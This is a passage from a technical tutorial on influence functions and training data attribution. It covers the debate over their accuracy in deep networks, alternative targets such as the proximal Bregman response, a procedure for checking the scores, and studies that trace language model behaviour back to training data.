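If training stopped early, deleting an example and then training to the end combines the effect of the deletion with the effect of finishing the training. Suppose the courier stops training at θ = 2.5, deletes the slow trip and then trains to the end. θ falls to 2, a shift of −0.5. If the courier had kept the trip and trained to the end, θ would have risen to 3. The shift of −0.5 is therefore the sum of +0.5 from finishing the training and −1 from the deletion. In a network that stopped far from a minimum, the effect of finishing can be much larger than the effect of one example.

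Negative curvature is worse, because dividing by it reverses the sign of the estimate in that direction. In an image classifier studied by Schioppa and colleagues, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was about −5, while the regulariser was on the order of 0.0001. Damping would have to exceed 5 to prevent the reversal, and it would then shrink the estimate about 500-fold in a direction with a curvature of 0.01. When Schioppa and colleagues solved the system with conjugate gradients, which require positive curvature, the scores had no predictive power, so they had to switch to a related solver that tolerates negative curvature.

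### From a correlation of 0.86 to "fragile"

Koh and Liang tested the estimate on a small convolutional network that classified images of handwritten digits. Its training had not converged, so they added damping. The predicted and actual changes in the loss on a test image still had a correlation of 0.86.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, noted that this network had only 2,600 parameters and was one of the few deep networks on which anyone had shown that the method works. They tested how far the result extended, starting with a network that classified iris flowers from a few measurements and was small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained it for 60,000 steps, then deleted one example at a time and trained for another 7,500 steps from the fitted parameters. Their query was the test flower with the highest loss, and they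 compared rankings among the most influential sixth of the training examples.

Removing weight decay, a penalty on the squared parameters, made the Hessian singular and lowered the rank correlation between the estimates and the retraining results from 0.97 to 0.51, even with damping. Widening the network's layers from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered it, while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose. An approximate solver did only slightly worse than the exact inverse, so solver error could not explain most of the decline.

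Basu and colleagues then returned to a setup like Koh and Liang's. With weight decay, the correlations were again good for the 100 highest-scoring training images, but much lower for 100 images around the 30th percentile of the scores. The scores in the second group are low and close together, which makes a high correlation harder to get. Still, a test on the top-scoring examples does not validate the scores of the others. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for both groups.

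Across several data sets and networks, the same method could also work well for one test image and badly for another. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, Basu and colleagues found that the retraining results were themselves noisy, so a low correlation there could come from noise in the benchmark as well as from error in the estimate.

### The proximal Bregman response

Bae and colleagues replied that the damped estimate is usually an accurate answer to a different question. Their alternative target is the proximal Bregman response. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters where training stopped and $f_j(\theta)$ the network's output for example $j$. In the notation used here, the response to deleting example $i$ is the θ that minimises

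$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}D_j\bigl(f_j(\theta),f_j(\theta^s)\bigr)\;-\;\ell_i(\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 .$$

The first term keeps the predictions close to those of the existing model. It uses the Bregman divergence, which measures how far the loss at a new output $y$ lies above its tangent at the old output $y^s$:

$$D_j(y,y^s)=\ell_j(y)-\ell_j(y^s)-\nabla\ell_j(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s)$$

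If the loss is convex in the output, this term is never negative, and it is zero when the prediction stays the same. For squared error and the usual classification loss, minimising it is the same as training on the model's own predictions instead of the labels. The existing parameters already fit those predictions perfectly, so minimising the term does not continue the model's unfinished training.

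The second term removes example $i$ by subtracting its loss. The first term also contains $\ell_i$, so the two copies cancel, leaving a term for example $i$ that is linear in its output. The objective therefore pushes that output towards a higher loss with constant force, while holding the other predictions in place.

The third term penalises distance from the existing parameters. It is the damping from the previous section, written as part of an objective. A large λ keeps the model near $\theta^s$ even if the data would be consistent with a larger change.

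In the courier example, each divergence is half the squared change in a prediction. With θ fully trained to 3 and λ = 0, the response to deleting the slow trip is θ = 2, which matches exact leave-one-out retraining. If training stopped at θ = 2.5, the response is 1.17. Deleting the trip moves θ farther in this case because the model predicts the slow trip even worse at 2.5 than at 3. The first-order formula, applied at 2.5, approximates this response as 1.7.

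#### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues move from retraining to the computed score in five steps and measure the difference that each step makes:

- The warm-start gap comes from continuing at the final parameters instead of the original starting point.
- The proximity gap comes from adding the penalty on distance.
- The non-convergence gap comes from replacing the training loss with the divergence from the existing predictions.
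- The linearisation error comes from treating the outputs as linear in the parameters and the loss as quadratic.
- The solver error comes from solving the linear system only approximately.

For each model they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. They measured each difference as the average distance between two networks' outputs on the training data.

| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver |
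|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer diagnosis | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Two-hidden-layer network, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, digits | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, digits | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

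Distances in different rows are not comparable, because the networks have different kinds of output. Within each neural network's row, the first three columns make up most of the total distance. Bae and colleagues call these three "gaps" because each measures the distance between answers to different questions, and they reserve "error" for the last two. The gaps dominate less for the transformer, whose two errors together exceed a quarter of its proximity gap.

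They also compared the estimated changes in test loss with three targets, using networks trained on a tenth of the digits. In the table below, the first three columns of numbers are Pearson correlations and the fourth is a rank correlation.

| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from the final parameters | Proximal Bregman response | Rank correlation with the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
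| Two-hidden-layer network | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues constructed the response by removing the main reasons for disagreement with the estimate, so the high correlations between the two mainly show that the calculation works as intended. The rank correlation of 0.52 for LeNet also shows that a few large effects can produce a high Pearson correlation even when much of the ranking is wrong.

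A second experiment gives more independent support. Bae and colleagues continued training twice, once with all the data and once without the chosen example, and took the difference. For the courier who stopped at 2.5, this would give 2 − 3 = −1, which excludes the effect of finishing the training. On four small networks, the scores had correlations of 0.52 to 0.92 with this difference, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 with the effect of continuing without the example. Unfinished training therefore explained much of the apparent failure in those networks.

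Some uses of the estimate, such as finding mislabelled examples, don't require it to agree with retraining. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of a set of digit images, then ranked all the images by self-influence under the response. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images.

The two groups agree that more weight decay brings estimates closer to the results of retraining, but they disagree about depth. Bae and colleagues saw no strong relationship between depth and any of the five differences. They also found smaller linearisation errors in wider networks, whereas Basu and colleagues found lower correlations there. Both findings can be true because linearisation error is only one of the five differences. More damping reduces the linearisation and solver errors, so the estimate matches its own target better, but it also widens the proximity gap,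 moving that target further from the results of retraining.

### Predicting a few more steps of training

Schioppa and colleagues accept that the formula can work without a convex objective, but they argue that the main problem is that training amplifies small differences. Two runs that differ only in one example's weight start out almost identical. But at each step, the small difference in their parameters changes the next gradient, which moves the parameters further apart.

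They prove a limit on this separation. Let ε be the change in weight and $S$ the sum of the learning rates over the run. Let $C\varepsilon$ be the most that the new weight can change the gradient, and $A$ a bound on how fast the loss and its gradient vary with the parameters. Then

$$\lVert\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\rVert\le C\varepsilon S\left(1+e^{2AS}\right).$$

The limit grows exponentially with the total learning rate $S$, so it may be far larger than the actual change. An experiment tested this by increasing the weight of 16 training examples partway through training, while keeping the data order and all other random choices fixed. It used BERT, a language model trained further to classify film reviews, and ResNet, an image classifier. For both models, the distance between the runs with and without the increased weight grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. Even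 in BERT's slower phase, the growth rate was between 30 and 130, so adding 0.023 to $S$ was enough to double the distance.

Influence functions rely on the assumption that a small change in an example's weight causes a proportionally small change in the parameters. Once the original and reweighted training runs have diverged, the slope at the original weight is a poor predictor of where the reweighted run ends up. Schioppa and colleagues tested this by lowering the weight of 32 training examples, one at a time, and tracking the loss on 16 test examples as training continued. After a few steps, the influence scores for BERT predicted the changes in loss well, but the correlation soon fell and then fluctuated around zero. For ResNet, the correlation was never as high and declined steadily.

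They conclude that comparing scores with full retraining is the wrong test, because the scores are predictive for only a limited number of further training steps. Bae and colleagues found little linearisation error in most of their networks, probably because their target penalises moving away from the existing model, which ordinary training does not do.

Schioppa and colleagues also used this narrower target to correct errors. When a model misclassified a test example, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong answer, changed their labels to the right answer, and trained for at most 50 more steps. For the film reviews, this corrected errors much more reliably than relabelling random examples that had the same label as the wrong prediction. For the images, where the scores were less predictive, it raised the success rate by only 2% and reduced the number of steps by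 6%.

### Following the whole training run

Deleting an example before training changes every step after its first use. Differentiating through the run accounts for those steps. Let $r_t$ be the derivative of the parameters at step $t$ with respect to the weight removed from example $i$. With learning rate $\eta_t$ and $H_t$ as the Hessian of the current batch's loss, each update gives

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\eta_t\,g_i(\theta_t).$$

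The first term carries forward the effect of earlier steps, and the curvature determines how much of that effect remains. The second term adds the effect of the current step and applies only when the batch contains example $i$. At the end of the run, $r_T$ estimates the shift caused by deleting example $i$.

Suppose the courier starts at θ = 0, uses all the trips at every step and sets the learning rate to 0.05.

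| Steps | θ with all trips | θ without the slow trip | True effect | Estimate from the derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 1.02 | −1.23 | −1.05 |
| 3 | 2.625 | 1.314 | −1.311 | −0.975 |
| Very many | 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.6 |

After long training, the derivative settles at −0.6, which is the first-order estimate at the minimum. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves a similar result for networks without assuming convexity. The result requires, among other things, that the learning rate shrink at a suitable pace, that training approach a local minimum quickly enough, and that the example's gradient have no component along the flat directions there. The derivative then approaches the influence function plus a term that lies along the flat directions and depends on the history of the run. In a small network that predicted the strength of concrete,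 predictions from the derivative and from the influence function had a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. The extra term hardly affected the predictions because the query's gradient had only a small component along it.

Schioppa and colleagues note that TracIn's running total omits the curvature from the first term, so earlier contributions carry forward unchanged. For the courier's parameter, such a total would keep falling by 0.3 at every step after θ reached 3, even though the real effect has stopped changing.

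Differentiating through a long run takes much more compute than one linear solve. SOURCE, a method from 2024, reduces this by dividing the run into segments and treating the gradients and curvature as steady within each. MAGIC, from 2025, computes the derivative for one fixed run by replaying its steps. In the GPT-2 experiment by Quirke and colleagues, differentiating through the run came far closer to the retraining results than EK-FAC did. However, such a derivative is specific to one run, and another random seed can give a different one.

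### Shifts in the distribution of trained models

Training a network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the initial parameters and the order of the data are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* therefore treats training as drawing a model from a distribution, and examines how deleting an example changes that distribution. To predict the change, one can train several models on the full data, shift each by the deletion's estimated effect on that model, and compare the shifted models with the originals.

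How much an example matters depends on which feature of the distribution of predictions across training runs is of interest. Deleting the example can change the average prediction, the variance between runs, or both. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the predictions would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, responds to any difference. In a small curve-fitting problem, deleting one point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs, so a ranking by average effect would have missed that point.

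*Distributional Training Data Attribution* tests how much these rankings differ by retraining on random subsets of the data. The top 10% of subsets by average effect and the top 10% by Wasserstein distance shared 47% of their members for the concrete network and 54% for a network trained on digits. The overlap between the top 10% by average effect and the top 10% by change in variance was only 8% and 11%, respectively, about what two random selections would share. Of the methods it compares, only differentiating through the training run predicts the changes in variance well.

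### Covariances over nearby parameters

Another approach avoids both the inverse Hessian and the training history. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, replace the single set of final parameters with a cloud of nearby ones. They give each θ a probability density proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_j\ell_j(\theta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2\Bigr),$$

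so that the cloud favours parameters that fit the data and lie close to $\theta^s$. The constant γ sets how close. To first order, the change in the average of a query quantity $q$ when one deletes example $i$ is

$$\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(\ell_i(\theta),q(\theta)\bigr).$$

Deleting the example gives more weight to parameters that fit it badly. If those parameters also have a high loss on the query, the covariance is positive and the query's loss rises.

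For the fully trained courier with γ = 0, the cloud is a normal distribution around 3 with a variance of 1/10. If the query is the 2 km delivery that took 5 minutes, the covariance between its loss and the slow trip's loss is −1.12, while the ordinary formula gives −1.2. The difference of 0.08 comes from the curvature of the two losses, which the ordinary formula ignores. Kreer and colleagues show that the leading term of their measure is the damped influence function, with γ as the damping.

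Software draws from the cloud by taking ordinary training steps with added noise and a pull back towards $\theta^s$. At each draw, it records the loss on every training example and every query. The method works for any differentiable network without approximating the curvature. According to Kreer and colleagues, it takes less compute than EK-FAC when there are few queries or when the analyst wants scores for individual tokens, and more when many queries can share one fit of the EK-FAC factors.

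In their retraining experiments, Kreer and colleagues report that the sampling-based estimate matched the best classical estimates and often outperformed strong baselines. On an image classifier, it also selected training images similar or identical to those that EK-FAC selected. This agreement is weaker evidence than the retraining results, because related methods can make the same mistakes. The sampler can also fail to cover the cloud adequately in a large network. Because γ is part of the definition of the target, analysts who choose different values of γ are estimating different quantities.

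### Why single deletions disappear in the noise

Removing one example from a large data set usually changes the model less than a new random seed does. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* tests this on the concrete network, using estimates computed by differentiating through the training run. The correlation across deletions between predictions and individual retrained models is close to zero, but it approaches 0.9 after averaging over hundreds of seeds for each deletion. The original and retrained models used independent seeds, so the agreement does not depend on matching individual runs.

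A short calculation shows why so many seeds are necessary. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the true effects across deletions, σ the standard deviation of the retraining noise, and $m$ the number of seeds per deletion. Even a perfect estimate can then reach an expected correlation of only about

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+\sigma^2/m}} .$$

Suppose the deletions typically change a query's loss by 0.002 and the noise between seeds is 0.02. With one seed, even a perfect method's predictions would have a correlation of only about 0.10 with the measured changes, so the method would look useless, but averaging over 400 seeds raises that ceiling to 0.89.

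Retraining on random subsets produces larger effects than removing one example at a time. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, each with an effect of about 0.002 that is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. Keeping a random half of them typically changes the loss by 0.1, or 50 times the effect of one example, because the standard deviation of the sum grows with the square root of the number of examples. The ceiling for a single seed is then 0.98. Each retrained model also gives information about every example instead of just one. This is the idea behind the linear datamodelling score that Hong and colleagues used, in which the prediction for each subset is the sum of its examples' scores.

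The test removes half the data, which is a large change, and Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error rises sharply as the removed share grows. A method could therefore fail the test and still be accurate for single deletions. A good result on random subsets also does not show that the top-ranked example is ranked correctly, because errors in individual scores can cancel when the scores are summed.

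Noise does not explain all the earlier failures. Basu and colleagues trained their iris network on the whole data set at every step and restarted from the same fitted parameters, so neither the seed nor the order of the data added randomness. The drop from 0.97 to 0.51 without weight decay must have another cause. For large image networks, the two explanations are harder to separate. The results on the concrete network also do not contradict the fading that Schioppa and colleagues observed, since individual runs can diverge unpredictably while their average shifts smoothly. But the concrete network trained for only 580 steps, and few analysts have the compute for hundreds of retraining runs per deletion to look for the same pattern in a large model.

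### A checking procedure

The following procedure works for any scoring method.

1. **Choose the target before computing anything.** The question determines which experiment counts as the right answer.

| Question | Experiment to compare with |
|---|---|
| What would a little more training on altered data do to this model? | Continue from the final parameters with and without the change, using the same batches |
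| How does this model respond if its other predictions stay nearly fixed? | Minimise the proximal Bregman objective |
| How would this particular run have ended without the example? | Retrain with the same seed and data order |
| How would models trained this way differ on average, or in their spread? | Retrain over many independent seeds |
| How would the average over nearby parameters change? | Sample again without the example |

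2. **Measure the retraining noise.** If the target involves new seeds, train about ten models on the full data, changing only the seed, and record the standard deviation of the query quantity. For a target that fixes the seed, repeat the original run to check that the software reproduces it.

3. **Choose several queries and a range of deletions.** Include training examples with high, middling and low scores, since Basu and colleagues found that accuracy depends on both the query and the score. If the noise is much larger than the predicted effects of single deletions, use random subsets.

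4. **Retrain with and without the data.** Use the same number of training steps for both, so that a smaller data set does not also mean less training. With $m$ seeds on each side, the standard error of the difference is $\sigma\sqrt{2/m}$. For a noise of 0.02 and ten seeds, this is about 0.009. An effect of 0.1 would stand out clearly, while an effect of 0.002 would be undetectable. An undetected effect may still be real, so report the standard error with it.

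5. **Report the correlation and its ceiling.** Give the rank correlation separately for each query as well as the average. A correlation of 0.3 is poor if the noise would allow 0.95, but close to the best possible if the ceiling is 0.35.

6. **Report the size of the error separately.** Suppose the true changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the predictions are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The correlation is perfect, but every prediction is ten times too small. The slope of a line fitted to the true changes against the predictions reveals this, since it is 10 instead of 1. It also helps to compare the average squared error with that of predicting no change at all.

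Approximate Hessians often give estimates of the wrong scale. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* finds that the changes predicted by EK-FAC look unreasonable without a correction factor. To choose the factor without retraining, the method multiplies training gradients by the true Hessian and then by the approximate inverse. An exact inverse would return the original gradients, so the method picks the factor that brings the results closest to them. The factor scales every prediction equally, so it cannot correct a ranking and makes no difference to the usual rank-based score.

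## Reading which training data shape a model's behaviour

An analyst with influence scores usually reads the highest-scoring training examples and looks for what they have in common. Any pattern found this way is a hypothesis about which data mattered, because texts that share one property usually share others. To test it, the analyst has to change the data and retrain the model.

In an example from *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model had to translate a short English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. The influential training text described a singer's career and mentioned neither dogs nor frisbees, but it alternated between English and Chinese sentences. The model may have learned to translate from texts like this one, or such texts may only have taught it to continue in Chinese after English, while its skill at translating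 came from elsewhere. An analyst could distinguish these explanations by shuffling the Chinese sentences so that they no longer match the English, then retraining. If the new model still translated well, the matching sentences were not necessary.

### Early uses on small models

Koh and Liang used influence to compare two models that give the same answer for different reasons. They trained both to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. One model was Inception, a large pre-trained image network, and they trained only its final layer. The other was a support-vector machine with a kernel that compares images by the distance between their pixel values.

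Both models correctly classified a photograph of a fish. For the support-vector machine, training images had less influence the more their pixels differed from that photograph. Similar-looking fish mostly helped the classification, and similar-looking dogs mostly hurt it. This pattern follows from the kernel, so it mainly confirms that the influence scores are sensible. Pixel distance mattered much less for the network. Its two most helpful images shared the distinctive look of a clownfish, and the fifth most helpful was a dog that the network represented very differently from the test fish.

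Koh and Liang did not report deleting these images and retraining. They did retrain the network's final layer in their earlier test of the attack that alters training images. The network had classified 591 test images correctly. Altering one training image, chosen separately for each test image, flipped 57% of these predictions. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. The derivative with respect to a training image can therefore show how to alter that image to change a prediction, but this experiment tested deliberately harmful changes and did not measure what the original images contributed.

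In another experiment, Koh and Liang deliberately altered the training data to cause errors. They used logistic regression to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days, based on 20,000 records with 127 features. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned. The model then misclassified many children in the test set.

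The influence scores revealed the problem, but the fitted coefficients did not, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the one that marks a patient as a child. For one misclassified child, the four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The three who had returned pushed the prediction towards the error, and the fourth pushed against it. When Koh and Liang calculated the effect of changing each feature in these four records, the child marker had by far the largest effect. The case was favourable because the model was convex and only four records carried information about young children.

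The scores can be less accurate when they are used to find mislabelled examples, as in the earlier experiments with spam and digits, because a reviewer checks every flagged example. A false alarm wastes a little time but does not lead to a wrong conclusion. Ambiguous examples can also affect a model's predictions. In the dog and fish data, the training image on which the network was least confident contained both animals, and altering that one image could flip several predictions.

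### Abstraction, word order and procedures in language models

Nobody can read a corpus of billions of words to find out in advance which texts should matter for a given output, so the first studies of large language models relied mostly on interpreting the top-ranked texts.

Grosse and colleagues compared models of several sizes. For the smaller models, the most influential training sequences often shared words or phrases with the query but little of its meaning. For the largest model, these sequences more often shared the query's theme. When the researchers translated queries into Korean and Turkish, English training sequences kept more of their influence in larger models. Both results suggest that larger models generalise from more abstract similarities.

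Word order mattered even in the largest model. A training sequence was influential when words related to the prompt came before words related to the completion, and the influence almost vanished when the order was reversed. For example, if the prompt is "The first president of the United States was" and the completion is "George Washington", a training sentence that begins with the name has little influence. This fits the models' training, in which they learn to predict each word only from the words before it.

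Sindlinger and colleagues note that Grosse and colleagues based their conclusions about surface features on qualitative analysis. A stronger test would be to retrain the model without the most influential sequences, but retraining a 52-billion-parameter model takes about as much compute as the original training run.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2025) compared the training documents that most influenced mathematical reasoning with those that most influenced factual recall, in models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Different factual questions had mostly different influential documents, whereas reasoning questions of the same type, such as finding the slope of a line, tended to share them. The most influential documents for reasoning often demonstrated a procedure in formulas or code and seldom contained the answer.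 Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models apply general procedures learned from many documents instead of retrieving stored answers. Confirming this would require training a model without the procedural documents and checking whether its reasoning gets worse.

The answers to factual questions turned up more often, but Sindlinger and colleagues report that documents supporting the fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

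### Influence compared with keyword search

If a top-ranked text repeats the words of the query, an ordinary search engine could have found it. The usual baseline is BM25, a formula that uses no information about the model. It scores a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

Sindlinger and colleagues cite two studies in which BM25 did better than influence scores at finding texts that support a fact. In *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek and colleagues (2022) trained a language model further on facts it did not already know, so they knew which examples had taught it each fact. BM25 was better at finding those examples than TracIn. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang and colleagues (2025) found that BM25 was also better at retrieving texts that state the fact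 than TrackStar, the influence method they introduced.

In a second test, Chang and colleagues trained the model for one more step on a retrieved text and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. TrackStar's texts raised it more than BM25's did. The two tests disagree because a text may state a fact that the model already predicts confidently, while another text can make the right answer more likely without stating the fact. BM25 is better for finding a source to cite, but its ranking is weaker evidence about what changed the model.

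### A test with the relevant data removed

In most of these studies, researchers judged a text relevant from its content, without checking that the model had needed it. Sindlinger and colleagues added this check, using models small enough to train repeatedly. They followed four steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical pattern, and find the training sentences that have it.
2. Train one model on the full corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences.
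3. Test both models on questions that depend on the property. Keep the questions that the full model gets right and the reduced model gets wrong.
4. For each of these questions, rank the training sentences by influence and count how many of the top ten have the property.

For grammar, each question was a pair of sentences, and a model got it right by giving the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

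| Pattern | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" with a quantity word | There are few cars. | There are all cars. |
| Reflexive pronouns | The boy hurt himself. | The boy hurt herself. |
| Wh-islands, where a question word stays with its noun | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? |
| Negative polarity items, such as "anymore", which need a negation or a similar context | I'm not playing anymore. | I'm playing anymore. |

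Each fact linked two names, such as Warsaw and Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the correct answer first among all candidates in three different phrasings. They considered only facts whose two names appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact the full model had learned, they removed every sentence containing both names. They also removed sentences containing only one of the names, unless that name appeared in at least 30,000 sentences.

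The table gives the results for the largest models. The grammar models and one of the fact models were trained on openly licensed text from Common Corpus, and the other fact model on Wikipedia. Precision is the share of the top ten sentences that have the property, for the best influence method in each row.

| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Questions kept | Precision in the top ten |
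|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 | 51% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 | 26% |

Even the low figures for facts are far better than chance. For the Common Corpus model, the filter removed about 891,000 sentences covering 113 facts, or roughly 8,000 per fact. The search for each fact also included 5 million other sentences, so ten sentences picked at random would rarely include one about the fact.

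#### How firmly removal established the cause

Guessing would give 50% on the grammar pairs, so removal brought accuracy on three of the four patterns close to chance or below it. Removal had the least effect on existential "there", the pattern with the highest precision in the table. Its accuracy fell by only 6.8 points, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences. In a hand-checked sample of 100 candidate sentences, the filter caught 78% of those with the pattern. For wh-islands, it caught only 62% of the relevant sentences, and 62% of those it flagged were correct, so the precision for that pattern depends on unreliable labels.

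The evidence for the facts is weaker still. Removing the sentences made the Wikipedia model lose 261 facts, but it also gained 158 that the full model had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removal sometimes eliminates a competing answer, since a model that has rarely seen "Warsaw" is less likely to choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. The full and reduced models also saw their data in different orders, which adds retraining noise. If these side effects caused as many losses as gains, only about 100 of the 261 losses came from the missing evidence. For the other lost facts, an influence method would not be wrong to leave the removed sentences off its list.

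The results also depend on how one measures a model's preference between sentences. Sindlinger and colleagues compared total probabilities, which favour shorter sentences. When they divided by length, the number of reflexive questions fell from 354 to 222 and K-FAC's precision rose from 30% to 46%. For polarity items, only 8 questions remained and precision fell from 51% to 28%. The ranking of the methods stayed the same.

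As a further check, they compared the questions in the table with questions where the model did not meet the criterion for having learned the pattern. If the scores reflect what the model learned, precision should be higher when it did learn the pattern. It was higher under almost every threshold they tried, but the difference was small for reflexives and wh-islands. For these two patterns, much of the precision may come from similarity between the sentences, whether or not the model had learned the rule.

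#### The keyword baseline

BM25 had 100% precision for reflexives and matched the best influence method on wh-islands, but it did worse than the best influence method in every other case.

The perfect score follows almost directly from the set-up. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked each sentence by the difference between its scores for the acceptable and unacceptable versions. If the versions differ only in "himself" and "herself", BM25 ranks sentences containing "himself" highest. The filter for reflexives had searched for the same words, so every such sentence counted as a hit.

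For facts, the same subtraction makes BM25 perform worse. If a question contrasts "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany", the shared words cancel and only the two countries remain. BM25 then scores a sentence that mentions only France about as highly as one that mentions both France and Paris. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues used only the correct statement.

#### What the other top sentences contained

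Many top-ranked sentences without the full pattern contained part of it. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive but links a male subject to a male pronoun. For polarity items, some sentences contained a negation without a polarity item, or the reverse. These sentences may be useful evidence for the model, but Sindlinger and colleagues did not test this by removing them separately.

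Reflexives were also easier to recover in models trained on less text. With more training, related constructions took up more of the top ten, which fits the trend towards abstraction that Grosse and colleagues described. But the sentences with the full pattern usually repeated the query's words. In the largest model, 96% of retrieved reflexive sentences used the same pronoun as the query, and 79% of retrieved polarity sentences used the same polarity item.

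For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues examined K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model. Of these, 19% contained both names and 66% contained just one. Sentences with one name are far more common, and they can still help a model choose an answer, because the model is more likely to guess a name it has seen often. The experiment cannot show which kind of sentence the model needed, because the filter removed both kinds for the less common names. Only sentences with both names count as hits in the precision figures, so some sentences from the removed set count as misses.

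Another 4% to 9% of the top sentences stated the same relation with a different answer, such as a sentence about the capital of Germany when the question was about France. Between 2% and 13% contained the wording of the relation but neither name.

#### How normalisation favours short texts

About 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a full verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these fragments mentioned one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute their high ranking to normalisation, which rescales every gradient to length 1.

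A sentence's gradient combines contributions from all its words. Suppose a fragment and a long sentence both mention Buenos Aires once, and each gradient has a component of 1 in the query's direction. The remaining words add a component at right angles to the query, of size 1 for the fragment and 7 for the long sentence. Both score 1 without normalisation, but scaling the gradients to unit length reduces the fragment's score to $1/\sqrt{1^2+1^2}=0.71$ and the long sentence's to $1/\sqrt{1^2+7^2}=0.14$. The fragment then ranks much higher because it contains little besides the name, even though the name has the same effect in both.

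An analyst who keeps the normalisation can check for this distortion by comparing the lengths of the top-ranked texts with the lengths of all texts in the search sample.

#### Limits of the study

Sindlinger and colleagues trained all their models on the GPT-2 design, with at most 356 million parameters and a single random seed each. They searched a sample of the corpus, and their name matching may have missed unusual spellings or references. They also chose properties that plausibly depend on specific sentences, so behaviour that emerges from many different kinds of text may be harder to trace.

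To test whether the models depended on the top-ranked sentences, one would also have to remove those sentences and retrain, as in some of the experiments below.

### How the choice of query changes the list

The influence formula works for any smooth quantity computed from the model. So far, the query has usually been the loss on a text, which combines everything that makes the text likely or unlikely, including its topic, vocabulary and format. An analyst who cares about only one of these can choose a narrower query.

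#### A contrast between two outputs

One way to narrow the query is to subtract the score for an alternative output. Let $s^+$ be the output of interest and $s^-$ an alternative that differs only in the relevant respect. The contrast for training example $i$ is

$$\nabla\ell(s^+)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i-\nabla\ell(s^-)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i .$$

Subtracting a training example's effect on one output from its effect on the other largely cancels the effects on whatever the two outputs share. For example, a training sentence about injured boys can rank high for "The boy hurt himself" because of its topic. It would raise the score for "The boy hurt herself" by a similar amount, so it ranks lower after the subtraction.

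Sindlinger and colleagues compared this contrastive ranking with one based on the acceptable sentence alone. The contrastive ranking had much better precision for reflexives and polarity items, but the two rankings were similar for existential "there", wh-islands and facts.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the alternative. Contrasting "himself" with "herself" targets data about gender agreement, while contrasting it with "him" would target data about when to use a reflexive at all. A long answer from a deployed model may have no natural alternative that changes only one thing.

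#### A concept inside the model

Traits such as flattery or malice can appear in countless different sentences, so the loss on one sentence is a poor measure of them. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead use a direction in the network's internal activity. Earlier research had found directions that seem to track, and partly control, a model's apparent personality. If $v$ is such a direction and $a(x;\theta)$ is the activity of one layer on input $x$, the query is

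$$q(\theta)=v^{\top}a(x;\theta).$$

The score then estimates how a training example changes the strength of the trait on that input, whatever words the model uses to express it.

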